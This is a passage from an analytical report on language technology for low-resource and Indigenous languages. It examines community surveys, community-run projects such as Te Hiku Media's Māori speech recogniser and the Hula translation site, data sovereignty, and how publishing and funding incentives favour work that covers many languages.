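Even so, the demand for translation and speech recognition in Indonesia is hard to reconcile with a general preference for hand-built resources. Rule-based translators exist for few languages, and the speech recognisers people use today are trained on data. The requests from endangered-language communities fit that preference better, but they are requests for lessons, and may reflect who answered as much as the languages themselves.

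### Who answers, and what they later use

All 23 people in Liu and colleagues' survey were teachers, so their enthusiasm for learning apps is unsurprising. Mager and colleagues warn that their respondents spoke for themselves and not for their peoples. Activists can be unusually keen on new tools. In Blaschke and colleagues' survey, the 115 respondents who took part in efforts to preserve their dialect rated many of the tools higher than others did. Excluding them hardly changed the order of preference, though their answers may have raised the percentages.

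Lack of experience also affects the answers. In Indonesia, people who had never used a digital assistant scored it 0.51, compared with 0.71 among those who had. Non-users may not have known what an assistant could do, or may have avoided assistants because they had no need for one. Assistants still came last among people who had used each tool, but by a very small margin.

Stated wishes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Blaschke and colleagues asked whether a tool would be useful but deliberately didn't ask whether people would use it, partly because they doubted people could predict this. Only 31 per cent thought suitable technology would lead them to use their dialect more. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), on the German dialects of South Tyrol in northern Italy, expects speakers to use Standard German with their devices, since they know it well and associate technology with standard languages.

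Asking people which languages they already use tells us more about their behaviour than asking what they want. The questionnaire in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) has people rank the languages they use with AI, with options including English, Dutch and Papiamento, a creole spoken in Aruba. But some people might choose English only because chatbots handle it better. A fair test would offer people a chatbot that works equally well in Papiamento and English and record which language they chose over several months.

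The surveys also miss many of the people who most need translation and speech tools. Al Kautsar and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in Indonesian, Mager and colleagues offered theirs in Spanish and English, and Lent and colleagues used English and French. A person who speaks only a local language, or who can't read, couldn't have filled in any of them without help. Finding out what such people want would take spoken interviews in their own language.

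## Reports from projects run with or by language communities

Projects that speakers run or help to run show what they choose to do with limited time and money, whereas surveys record what they say they would like. The five projects described here, one of them still at an early stage, range from one linguist's work in an Aboriginal community to a research network that spans Africa. The questions for each are who started it and made the decisions, what people built and what it cost, who uses the result, who controls the data, and what went wrong.

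### Steven Bird in Arnhem Land

Bird's case against building translation software for small oral languages came partly from his own failed plan. In his 2020 paper, he counts himself among the linguists who put data collection ahead of what communities wanted. About five years earlier, when he first went to Arnhem Land, an Aboriginal region in northern Australia, he was imagining "language capture on an even larger scale".

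Under such plans, speakers record stories, which other people transcribe and translate. Engineers train software on the results so that it can process more recordings, and the material is eventually meant to reach classrooms and help keep the language alive. Bird came to doubt the last step. After 25 years of linguists documenting endangered languages, he found "scant evidence" that their work had played a significant part in saving any.

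In the Kunwinjku-speaking community where Bird lived, the plan failed much earlier, at transcription. He reports that local people had no interest in the tedious work of writing out recordings word for word. Their own transcripts were more like notes, with enough detail for them to retell the story. They preferred to stop at an important word and talk about what it meant. When he asked two friends, Stuart Guymala and Ray Nadjamerrek, about their hopes for their language, they talked about knowledge and children.

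Bird replaced full transcription with a method he calls sparse transcription:

1. A person or a program picks out a few recognisable words in a recording and leaves the rest blank.
2. Speakers and learners discuss those words and add what they learn to a shared lexicon.
3. With a larger lexicon, they can find more words in this recording and in others.
4. Each round fills in more of the text and makes it easier to search the collection by topic.

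An afternoon's work can produce a sparse transcript that helps a teacher find a story about a particular place, while a full transcript is of little use for training until somebody finishes it. Sparse transcription combines a hand-built lexicon with automatic search, so it doesn't clearly belong to either side of the argument about hand-building.

The purpose of the software changed too. Bird now saw openings for tools that help people learn a language by ear and tools that search untranscribed archives, but not for translation. He quotes a Canadian researcher, Roland Kuhn, who reported that apart from the Inuit, no Indigenous community his team had spoken to showed much interest in machine translation between its language and English or French. Most of the 22 people whom Mager and colleagues questioned in the Americas, however, thought translation would help. The communities may differ,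 but the way the subject came up may also matter, since people can approve of translation when a questionnaire mentions it and still never ask for it in conversation.

Bird started the work as an outsider, with money from the Australian Research Council and a government programme for Indigenous languages and arts. The traditional owners of the land approved it, and so did the board of Warddeken Land Management, which runs the local ranger programme. He also needed a permit from the Northern Land Council. The project seems to be at about Level 4 on Olewale and colleagues' scale, since local priorities reshaped its goals. Bird argues that local people should have sovereignty over their data, but neither paper specifies who stores the recordings he made or who may use them.

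Bird's account is good evidence that the goals changed, because he is describing the failure of his own approach. It is weaker evidence that the new tools work better, since neither paper reports how many people used them or whether children learned more Kunwinjku. Readers also get the community's views mainly through Bird, who regretted that he hadn't found a way to write the 2020 paper with an Indigenous colleague.

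### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a charity that has broadcast in the far north of New Zealand since 1990. Five iwi, or tribes, own it collectively (RNZ, *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools*, 2024). Over three decades the station recorded many interviews with elders who were native speakers. The recordings were hard to search without transcripts, and transcribing them by hand would have taken years. According to the App Store listing for *Kōrero Māori*, the station's recording app, the original aim was to automate the transcription of thousands of hours of Māori archives.

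In the slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022), one of Te Hiku's leaders, explains that large technology companies saw no economic opportunity in Māori at the time, "so we had to build our own".

Mahelona and Jones (2020) report in *Indigenous ASR* that the station collected more than 300 hours of recordings with matching text in ten days. Meta aimed for ten hours per language when it commissioned recordings for its 1,600-language speech recogniser. As a radio station, it already had an audience that knew and trusted it, which probably made the campaign much easier than it would have been for an overseas company. Māori also has more speakers than most Indigenous languages, with about 71,000 who are highly proficient and 190,000 who can hold a conversation.

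Te Hiku trained its first recogniser on nearly 400 hours of recordings. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data later grew to about 5,000 hours and the word error rate on Te Hiku's own test fell from 27 to 10 per cent. Not all of the added material was in Māori, because Te Hiku wanted the recogniser to cope with people who switch between Māori and English.

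#### A release that the speakers stopped

Leoni and colleagues, who all work at Te Hiku, also report that their recogniser tended to stop transcribing when a second person began to speak, and started again only when the first speaker returned. The team made artificial examples by joining clips of different speakers, and used them to train a new version. It handled changes of speaker better and had a lower overall error rate.

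But the new version failed on a northern pronunciation that earlier versions had handled. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so they say *hakarongo* for *whakarongo*, "to listen", though everyone spells it with *wh*. The new version turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which Leoni and colleagues call gibberish.

At Te Hiku, three or four engineers review the error rates, two or three language specialists read the transcripts, and then they all meet. In this case, the team held back the release because the specialists objected, despite the better score. The team was willing to release it with another new fault, a confusion between *ko* and *kua*, because either word gave a grammatical sentence.

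The engineers suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English they had recently added, in which the sound *h* is normally written with an *h*. They balanced it with about 90 hours of recordings from around New Zealand with a lot of regional variation, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that mixed the two languages. The dialect reappeared in the output, and the error rate fell further.

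This is some of the best evidence that control by speakers can change a product. Anyone judging by the error rate alone would have released a recogniser that misspelled the speech of the people it was for. A company might have caught the fault by hiring Māori testers, but the testers would have needed the authority to delay the release. The fix, however, was a better choice of training data rather than a rule about *wh*.

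#### A test of its own

In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain why Te Hiku doesn't rely on standard benchmarks. They marked the Māori part of FLEURS, a speech test that uses sentences from an older version of FLORES-200, as they would a student's work. The recordings had only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. The translator made beginners' grammar mistakes and used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe heavy traffic. The sentences mentioned Māori people four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

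Te Hiku's replacement, Te Taumata, has 37 speakers and consists mainly of interviews and conversation. One part contains speech from four elders born before 1930. Other parts cover younger people, New Zealand English, and speech that switches between Māori and English, much of it from community gatherings.

As the recogniser improved on the elders' speech, it got worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest that this is because FLEURS contains no speech like the elders'. That may be part of the reason, but the recogniser also got slightly worse on bilingual speech and on younger first-language speakers in Te Hiku's own test, so some of the decline on FLEURS could be a real loss of accuracy with other kinds of Māori. The team accepted the loss because the community's priority was to restore the sound of native speakers, although they also say that learners and younger speakers are the most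 likely to use this technology. A company trying to please the most users would probably have made the opposite choice.

Duncan and colleagues also use Te Taumata to compare their recogniser with OpenAI's Whisper and with MMS, an older multilingual speech system from Meta. Te Hiku's is far smaller, with 120 million parameters against 1,550 million for Whisper and 1,000 million for MMS. But the test favours Te Hiku's recogniser, because the recordings come from the station's archive and lean towards the northern dialect. Te Hiku doesn't release the recordings, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

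ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech software, gives word error rates for Māori on the FLEURS benchmark of 36.5 per cent for a version of Whisper and 15.6 per cent for its own Scribe. These rates can't be fairly compared with Te Hiku's 10 per cent because the recordings are so different. A fair comparison would need new recordings from several regions, chosen and transcribed by people with no stake in any of the systems. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes a plan for part of this work. The project would compare automatic Māori transcripts of archive recordings with human ones, and include different dialects, chants and songs.

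#### Money, users and the position in 2026

Community-controlled projects can still receive state funding, though few languages have a government willing to pay as much as New Zealand's has. Its Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment funded the research in both of Te Hiku's papers, and Mahelona's 2022 slides list "$15M in funding", with no currency given. According to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, the ministry's support covers a seven-year programme called Papa Reo, which is also meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build speech tools.

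Other groups do use the results. *Papa Reo*, a program by the research group NZILBB, sends recordings to Te Hiku's recogniser. The University of Auckland's *Building an AI pronunciation coach for te reo Māori learners* (2025) describes software, developed with Te Hiku's support, that identifies how a learner has mispronounced a word. The software grew out of several years of recordings in which students introduced themselves in Māori and received feedback. Speakers have also asked Te Hiku for captions and transcripts of archives. These signs are encouraging, but they don't show how many people use the recogniser or how much of the archive it has made searchable.

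By 2026 Te Hiku was no longer the only developer working on Māori speech technology. ElevenLabs sells Māori speech recognition, so the lack of interest that Mahelona described has at least partly ended. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes an artificial Māori voice that two other researchers, Keegan and Eng, built from less than eight hours of good recordings, though developers usually recommend hundreds. The voice can run offline. In a listening test, 68 fluent speakers heard both human and artificial speech. Generating speech is a different task from recognising it, but this voice shows how little data some useful tools need.

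Te Hiku's 10 per cent figure dates from 2024, and general systems have improved since. The strongest remaining arguments for its system are that it understands how northern elders speak, which a new test could check, and that Māori control it.

### Masakhane

Masakhane is a grassroots research community for African languages. Olewale and colleagues credit it with translation datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 of them, most of which have millions of speakers. Masakhane covered these languages by bringing in more people who knew them, whereas Meta reached its 202 languages with one model and a large team of engineers.

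Masakhane involves these people partly by giving them credit. Radiya-Dixit (2024), in *Local AI Research Groups are Preserving Non-English Languages in the Digital Age*, explains that it recognises data and lived experience as grounds for authorship, as well as analysis and writing. Its 2020 paper on participatory translation research has nearly 50 authors. Such credit is unusual, and in a survey that Radiya-Dixit cites, only 33 per cent of researchers working on less-resourced languages said they consistently received credit for helping to create a dataset or model.

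Authorship is valuable to a student or a lecturer, but a market trader who checks translations may get little from it. People who join a research network are also likely to be well educated and already interested in AI. Their decision to work on machine translation shows what African researchers chose when they set the agenda, but it is weaker evidence of what most speakers of their languages would choose.

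Masakhane's work has since moved closer to commercial products through a partnership with Lelapa AI, an African company. Lelapa sells transcription and content analysis in Afrikaans, isiZulu and Sesotho, three of South Africa's official languages. The drop from more than 30 languages in Masakhane's research to three in Lelapa's products suggests that supporting a product is much harder than publishing a benchmark. Much of Masakhane's labour has been voluntary, so the full cost of the research is difficult to estimate.

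AI4Bharat, a comparable Indian group, has clearer evidence that its tools are used. Radiya-Dixit reports that the supreme courts of India and Bangladesh use them to translate judicial documents, and that a national education programme uses them to subtitle lectures. The courts' adoption shows that they found the tools worth using, though not that the translations are accurate. For a speech collection in 22 languages, AI4Bharat wrote role-plays for particular regions, including one about the kinds of rice native to Palakkad in southern India. It also made some recordings over ordinary telephone lines so that people without smartphones would be represented.

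### Vavanagi

The Hula project in Papua New Guinea began in a WhatsApp group. Members of the community already used WhatsApp to discuss canoe racing, church and history, and those in the language group were talking about a long-running effort to translate the Bible. Somebody asked whether AI could speed up the translation. That would require a collection of translated sentences, so a member with a technical background built a website for creating one.

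Some of the people whom Mager and colleagues questioned didn't want machines to translate Western religion, but the Hula group chose Bible translation for itself. Respecting that decision means accepting a goal that many critics of top-down technology would not have chosen.

The site works in four stages:

1. An administrator uploads English sentences.
2. Translators write the Hula version and can add a recording.
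3. Reviewers check that the translation is clear, consistent and culturally appropriate, and send it back with comments if it needs work.
4. The administrator exports the approved sentences.

So far 77 translators and four reviewers have produced 12,124 sentence pairs containing 9,556 different Hula words. The first 2,000 sentences took two weeks, and a later batch of 1,500 took three days. Reviewers approved 91 per cent at the first attempt. The reviewers also administer the WhatsApp group, so the people in charge of the data are those whose authority was already accepted.

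The technology cost less than 20 US dollars in total, including the web address. The founder isn't a web developer and used AI coding assistants to build a site that suits how the community works. General-purpose AI, developed by large companies for a global market, made it cheaper for a small community to run its own project.

Paying the translators costs more than the website. Members who don't translate contribute between 10 and 100 kina each to a prize pool, from which translators earn 0.10 kina per sentence. Most contributors live in towns and use Hula less, while most translators live in the village. At that rate the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina, or a few hundred US dollars. The average translator would have earned about 16 kina for about 157 sentences, so most were presumably not doing it for the money.

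Olewale and colleagues surveyed only eight of the translators, who gave the site an average of 73.4 out of 100 for ease of use. They were less sure that they would like to use it often. Some wanted to enter more than one Hula translation for a sentence, and others asked to see how people had translated similar sentences. The survey evaluated a tool for collecting data because there is no machine translator for Hula to evaluate yet.

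When the group trains a translation model, the model may perform poorly. The neural model that Aulamo and colleagues trained on about 25,000 Finnish and North Sámi pairs translated news poorly, and the Hula collection is half that size, with a median sentence length of eight words. A larger multilingual model might partly compensate through transfer from other languages. The group also hopes to build a speaking translator for use in markets, where short sentences and a narrower vocabulary could be enough.

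Starting from English will tend to leave out Hula words that have no English equivalent, as it did with the Scottish Gaelic lexicon. The reviewers also noticed many borrowings from Tok Pisin, the country's main trade language, such as *ketolo* for "kettle". Young people in the village often speak Tok Pisin among themselves, so these words reflect real usage, but English sentences about things like kettles probably lead speakers to use more of them. The group may later record oral histories, place names and songs, which would let speakers start from Hula.

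Two of the three people who wrote the paper work at the University of Melbourne, and an Australian research grant supported it. This is consistent with the group's Level 5 rating, since the idea, the website and the reviewers all came from the community. But the best-known example of full community control also had academic help, at least in presenting its work to other researchers.

### A new project in Canada

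The Indigenous scientists Caroline and Michael Running Wolf lead First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), according to Simon Fraser University's *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026). They are working with the Gwich'in and the Kwakwaka'wakw in Canada, the Makah in Washington State and the Yawanawá in Brazil. Community members and language experts first develop a curriculum, then put together recordings with matching text. The team trains AI on the language, for tasks such as speech recognition, only after these steps are done.

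With this order, the community still has a course and a set of recordings if the AI turns out badly. The need is also pressing. Caroline Running Wolf says that some communities have five speakers left, or none who learned the language as their first. Transcribing an hour of speech by hand can take up to 40 hours, and only someone who knows the language can do it. A speech recogniser that produced a rough draft could save much of that time.

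A supercomputing centre backs FLAIR, and Canada's national AI strategy mentions it, but as of October 2026 the project was still describing its plans. Its leaders are Indigenous, but they work with four separate peoples, so a rating depends more on how far each people governs its own part of the project than on who leads the whole.

### Who controls the recordings

Te Hiku has developed its own kind of licence. The version for its speech tools, published by Papa Reo, is named after *kaitiakitanga*, which roughly means guardianship, and grants access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. The licence recognises that public tools are important but adds that most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from them. When anyone may use a model, the organisations with the most computers and engineers usually gain the most. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the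 future* (2025) reports that the licence forbids discrimination, surveillance and tracking, and that people who contribute data still own it.

Once a model is public, as Meta's recogniser is, its developer can do little to stop people using it for surveillance. Te Hiku can refuse a request, but somebody has to judge which uses fit Māori values. New Zealand has more than 100 iwi with their own dialects and knowledge, and Te Hiku belongs to five of them. A group elsewhere in the country might reasonably want its own say over recordings of its elders.

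Written conditions can make control more definite. In the collaboration RNZ announced in 2024, the terms for archive recordings cover only material that has already been broadcast. They rule out financial gain from access to the recordings, forbid any reuse the parties haven't agreed to, and require a review of whether the tools handle dialects and old names better. A later dispute would be easier to settle with terms like these than with an appeal to shared values.

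A licence does not bind a company that takes data without asking for permission. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori from the web, more than three times as much as Te Hiku had for its first speech recogniser. Indigenous experts objected that taking such data without consent risks abuse and distortion of their cultures. In the slides, Mahelona therefore advises communities not to keep their recordings on "free" platforms such as YouTube and Facebook.

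Where data is stored is a separate question from who governs it. Vavanagi keeps its sentences in Firestore, Google's database service. The community therefore depends on Google's terms and prices, though this doesn't make the data public or give Google control of the project. Keeping a server in the village would remove that dependence but would cost far more than 20 dollars. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes a gathering in Montréal where participants had designed tools to run locally, with no data leaving the network. Many First Nations in Canada follow the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Vavanagi would do well on the first three and less well on possession.

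In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) quotes the technologist Amber Craig on plans at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, to recover data about its land and water that others hold and host it there. For languages with many scattered contributors, a catalogue may be enough. According to Radiya-Dixit, the Indonesian project NusaCrowd helps researchers find datasets without copying or storing them, so the people who made the datasets keep control of them.

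Community control also has disadvantages for outsiders. Because Te Hiku keeps its benchmark private, independent researchers can't easily confirm its results, and developers of general models can't use it to find their models' mistakes in Māori. Duncan and colleagues reply that they made the benchmark mainly for their own community and that they share tools with others who work on Māori speech. Releasing a small part of it for testing, on the condition that it not be used for training, would partly address these problems, though it would depend on companies following that condition.

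### Control by speakers and the choice of method

These projects don't support the assumption that communities in control will prefer to build things by hand.

| Project | Who started it | Method | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in Arnhem Land | An outside linguist | A shared lexicon with automatic search | No figures |
| Te Hiku Media | A Māori radio station | A trained speech recogniser | Other organisations have adopted it, but no count of users |
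| Masakhane | African researchers | Trained translation models | A partner company sells products in three languages |
| Vavanagi | A Hula community member | Sentences for training a translator | 77 contributors, no finished translator |
| FLAIR | Indigenous scientists | A curriculum, then trained speech tools | None yet |

Four of the five projects chose to train AI or to collect data for it, and for two of them the method followed from the task. Te Hiku had little alternative, because it aimed to transcribe a huge archive and nobody has a practical way to write a speech recogniser by hand. The Hula group wanted faster translation and had no rule-based translator.

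These reports are a sample biased toward communities that chose language technology. Several appeared at language technology conferences, and a community that spent its time on a printed dictionary would have little reason to write for them. Speakers who decided against technology altogether are even less likely to appear. The projects show that some communities want trained AI and can run it themselves, but not how often communities would choose it.

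Building the trained systems also took a great deal of manual work. Te Hiku's language experts wrote guidelines for spelling, numbers and the division of speech into sentences. One person transcribed each recording, a senior expert reviewed the transcript, and the two discussed any passage they couldn't make out. Vavanagi's reviewers do similar work on translations. In both projects, people who know the language give training examples the careful attention that Helm, Bella and colleagues want such people to give dictionary entries.

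### Projects that nobody writes up

Nearly all this evidence comes from people describing their own work. They know the details, but they also have funders and communities to satisfy. Even the failures they report ended fairly well. Leoni and colleagues repaired their recogniser, and Bird found a method that people liked better. A project that loses its only programmer, or breaks up over a spelling dispute, seldom leads to a paper. Bird warns that a researcher may spend years building relationships and then see the project shut down.

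A funder could correct for this by visiting every language project it supported in a given year, five years later, to find out whether the software still ran, who held the data and how many people had used the tool in the past month. Bird proposes further questions, such as how much of the money reached Indigenous participants, whether local people can keep the product going, and how they judge the project. Vavanagi reports its rate of pay, and Te Hiku reports that nine of the 11 people on its data science project are Indigenous. None of the projects reports how many people use a finished tool in a typical month, although any online service could count them.

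Such counts would miss some of what people value. Bird describes dictionary work in which an outsider wants a finished book, while local people enjoy exploring the words with elders and visiting the places where the stories belong. If hardly anyone opened the dictionary afterwards, the project would be a failure by number of readers, but the people who made those visits might not consider it one.

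## How publishing and funding reward work that scales

When funders and conference reviewers don't know how many people use each language project, they have to compare projects by other figures, such as the average score across many languages or the cost per language. Work on a single language looks poor by both measures, however good it is.

### Averages and costs

Suppose a benchmark covers 200 languages, scores each one out of 100 and ranks systems by their average. One team spends two years on a single language and raises its score by 20 points, which lifts the average by 20 ÷ 200, or 0.1 points. Another team adjusts its training method and gains one point in every language, which lifts the average by 1 point. Even if the first team had raised its language's score from 0 to 100, the average would have risen by only 0.5 points, half the second team's gain.

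Speakers might well rank the two results the other way round. Few people would notice a one-point gain, but a 20-point gain could turn an unusable speech recogniser into one that produces a helpful first draft. A benchmark could reflect this by also counting the languages in which a system is good enough to use, although somebody would have to decide what "good enough" means in each language, and few people are qualified to judge.

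Suppose that building a tool by hand costs $300,000 per language, while a general system costs $20 million to develop and another $5,000 for each language it covers. The general system saves $295,000 per language, so it is cheaper overall if it covers at least 68 languages (20,000,000 ÷ 295,000 ≈ 67.8).

| Languages covered | Hand-built tools | General system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 | $20,005,000 |
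| 67 | $20,100,000 | $20,335,000 |
| 68 | $20,400,000 | $20,340,000 |
| 200 | $60,000,000 | $21,000,000 |
| 1,600 | $480,000,000 | $28,000,000 |

On these figures, a funder that cares about a dozen languages should still prefer hand-building, but only if the general system doesn't exist yet. Once a company has spent the $20 million for its own reasons, a community choosing a tool compares $300,000 with $5,000. If AI help with writing grammars cut the cost of hand-building to $50,000, the crossover would move to 445 languages, but the community would still compare $50,000 with $5,000.

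Real costs vary too much to replace the invented ones. They range from a few hundred dollars for Vavanagi's collection of sentences to the $15 million (currency unspecified) that Te Hiku's slides list as funding. A funder would learn very little from the cost per language of projects this different.

Both sums leave out quality, use and control. The $5,000 might buy a recogniser that gets four characters in ten wrong, and the $300,000 might buy a dictionary that nobody uses. Cost per regular user would be a fairer measure. If the recogniser had ten regular users and the dictionary had 3,000, they would cost $500 and $100 per user. A community that adopts the cheaper tool may also depend on the tool's owner for corrections and have no say in the next version, though an open release reduces that dependence.

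### Which languages researchers write about

Helm, Bella and colleagues argue that publishing has a similar effect. They say that work on low-resource languages is worthy of a top publication only if it meets three conditions:

1. It offers a solution for several languages at once, preferably tens or hundreds.
2. It uses mainstream AI, meaning neural networks.
3. It needs very little or no knowledge from speakers of the languages or experts in them.

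In their account, researchers turned to these languages in the 2010s because rapid progress in English had left few interesting problems. The typical paper collects web text, trains a model on it and reports an improvement of a few percentage points in languages that the researchers can't read. Compiling a lexicon for one language with its speakers would involve none of these steps.

Lane Schwartz examined papers accepted between 2013 and 2021 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference in the field. He found that 83 per cent were explicitly or implicitly about English, and that 97 per cent were about Indo-European languages, the family that includes English, Spanish and Hindi.

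*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 7,906 papers from ACL and related conferences, mostly from 2023 to 2025.

| Languages studied | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 6,152 | 78% |
| One language other than English | 350 | 4% |
| Several languages, at least some of them named | 903 | 11% |
| Several languages, none of them named | 333 | 4% |
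| No particular language | 168 | 2% |

The drop from 83 to 78 per cent may not be real, because the two counts used different methods and covered different conferences. The table fits the first of the three conditions as a tendency. Papers on several languages outnumber papers on a single language other than English by about 3.5 to 1. Of the 350 papers in the latter group, 178 are about Chinese. The other 172, or 2 per cent of all papers, cover all the remaining languages studied alone, but they are enough to show that covering many languages isn't a strict requirement.

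We also can't tell from published papers why so few of them are about single languages. Reviewers may have rejected such work, or researchers may never have written it.

Some of this work appears in less prominent places. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) searched abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for language names and found that most of the papers naming one came from workshops, which are smaller, less prestigious meetings usually held alongside a main conference. The pattern held for every category of language, including the largest, so it doesn't show a prejudice against small ones in particular. A workshop may also suit a paper on Quechua better than a large conference does, because its reviewers are more likely to know something about the language.

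### Collecting data and building models

Dictionaries and annotated texts are classed as resources, which have long had lower status in the field than model design. In *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, Rogers (2021) reports that the machine learning track at ACL 2020 received nearly three times as many submissions as the track for resources and evaluation. EMNLP, another leading conference, had no resources track that year. Rogers also quotes an ACL reviewer from 2019 who complained that a paper mostly described a corpus and contained "little scientific contribution".

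That complaint can be reasonable, since research conferences exist partly to spread methods that other people can reuse, and a dictionary compiled in the usual way may not contain a new one. Such a dictionary can still be very useful to the people who speak the language. But researchers need publications to get jobs, and Rogers describes engineers who have to produce papers in two months to keep up, while a good grammar of an undocumented language takes longer than that.

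The imbalance in submissions has since narrowed. In *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) counted 313 direct submissions to the machine learning track and 213 to resources and evaluation, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. The main conference accepted 28 per cent of the resources papers and 21 per cent of the machine learning papers. The chairs' figures imply that resources and evaluation made up about 7 per cent of accepted main-conference papers in 2023. By 2025 it made up 12.4 per cent of the main track, second only to applications at 13.1 per cent, according to a post on the website CSPaper.

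Because the track also includes tests for large language models, which researchers have been producing in great numbers, this is not evidence of a revival of hand-built dictionaries. The word "resource" can be applied loosely. Looking for benchmarks, Occhini and colleagues found 7,417 papers in the ACL Anthology whose titles contained words such as "dataset", "benchmark", "corpus" or "shared task". The search was sensible for that purpose, but it would miss a paper called "A Dictionary of Hula" or "A Morphological Analyser for Kven".

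These records show that conferences accept data work at least as readily as other work, which weakens the claim that resources in general are rarely judged competitive. But none of the records counts hand-written lexicons and grammars separately, so they don't show whether a hand-written lexicon would be accepted as readily as a chatbot benchmark.

### How reviewers treat other languages

Reviewers sometimes hold the choice of language against a paper. Barkhordar and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who wanted researchers to test their method on Japanese as well as Korean. Another reviewer asked why a study of compound words covered only Sanskrit, when German also has them.

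Barkhordar and colleagues call a comment negatively biased if the reviewer marks a paper down for its language or demands languages the paper never claimed to cover. A request for more languages is fair if the paper claims its method works in any language. They also looked for positive bias, where a reviewer praises the choice of language without engaging with the research. They and two other researchers labelled 529 extracts by hand, tested six AI models on them, and used the most accurate one to search 15,645 reviews.

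The model found a biased comment of either kind in 14.8 per cent of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4 per cent for papers on English. Negative comments alone appeared in 71 of 676 reviews for the other languages and 43 of 12,125 for English, a rate about 30 times as high. Even papers on Chinese, which has more than a billion speakers, received negative comments in 31 of 352 reviews. In the hand-labelled extracts, reviewers demanded more languages in 62 per cent of the negative comments. In others, they belittled the likely impact (16 per cent), questioned the choice of language (12 per cent) or asked for results in English (9 per cent).

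Negative comments appeared in 2.2 per cent of reviews of papers presenting data or benchmarks, compared with 0.7 per cent for papers presenting models. Barkhordar and colleagues suggest this is because the language is more visible in a dataset. They also warn that papers on other languages may more often be about data, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

A paper can succeed despite a hostile comment. Nearly 90 per cent of the reviews of papers on a single language other than English contained no negative bias, and most of the papers in the collection had been successful. The true rate of biased reviews could therefore be higher, since papers that failed because of such comments would mostly be missing.

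Evidence from acceptance decisions at ACL 2023 suggests otherwise. Rogers and colleagues found that neither the number of languages in a paper nor the inclusion of a language other than English had a statistically significant effect on its chance of acceptance. For each category, the table compares the acceptance rate of papers whose authors assigned them to it with the rate for all other papers.

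| Type of contribution | Acceptance rate | Rate for all other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Data resources | 49.3% | 46.4% |
| Approaches for low-resource settings | 49.8% | 46.3% |
| Standard engineering experiments | 46.7% | 47.3% |

The organisers had worked to bring this about. The ACL review form stated that new data resources were welcome, "particularly for low-resource languages". The organisers also tried to find reviewers who knew the languages concerned, and managed it for 64 per cent of the 1,167 reviews of papers that named a language other than English. Authors were less likely to complain about these reviews, according to ACL (2023). The results may therefore show what organisers can achieve when they try, and other conferences may do worse.

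The test could also have missed a modest disadvantage. At three reviews per paper, the 1,167 reviews cover about 390 papers, and in a sample that small, a gap of four or five percentage points might not be statistically significant. "Low-resource settings" can also include methods for English that work with little data. Still, if reviewers had been rejecting most papers on small languages, these figures would have shown it.

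### Large claims for small languages

When reviewers ask why anyone should care about a language, authors have a reason to promise that their work will change its speakers' lives. *Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) examined the justifications given in 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource technology. Serving a community was a stated goal in 55 per cent of the papers, and reducing inequality in 48 per cent.

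They judged that 11 per cent made unsupported claims about decolonisation or saving a language, and that 14 per cent presented technology as a solution to a social or political problem without showing how it would work. They also paired ten of these papers with ten on the same tasks in English or Chinese. The multilingual papers more often promised benefits such as disaster relief or less ethnic tension, sometimes when the researchers had only made a benchmark. The papers on English and Chinese mostly promised better performance.

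The 11 and 14 per cent describe the papers sampled, not the whole field. The team chose well-known papers and searched for others using terms such as "revival" and "decolonization", which would tend to find the grandest claims. They read mainly abstracts and introductions, where researchers argue hardest for the importance of their work, and two team members did all the labelling. Their comparison of paired papers is more informative about a difference between languages, but it covers only ten pairs.

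The team suggests that pressure from reviewers may explain some of the exaggeration. One could test this by comparing preprints with the published versions. If the promises grew mainly in papers whose reviewers had questioned the choice of language, that would support the explanation.

Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla also doubt that large projects help new researchers much. The number of papers with at least 15 authors rose from nine in 2020 to 135 in 2025, and people whose first paper was one of these almost never published again. But those who first published in 2025 have had little time to publish again, and the team doesn't report how often newcomers on smaller papers do so. A speaker who helped check translations may also never have wanted a research career.

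### Researchers' own motives

Many people work on low-resource languages for reasons that have little to do with conferences. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 practitioners between June and October 2024 who together worked on more than 70 such languages. Most of their projects were academic. Scientific interest was the most common motive, at 81 per cent, and 72 per cent wanted to build language technology. Of those who wanted to build it, 60 per cent were interested in doing so for their own languages and 38 per cent for as many languages as possible.

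So a researcher's attachment to a language can compete with the incentive to cover hundreds. Of these researchers, 59 per cent said they wanted to contribute to research on large language models, so they don't necessarily prefer to build things by hand. When naming the shortcomings in existing data and tools that had drawn them to the work, 78 per cent cited a lack of data, 58 per cent data that misrepresents the language, and 54 per cent tools that don't match what users need.

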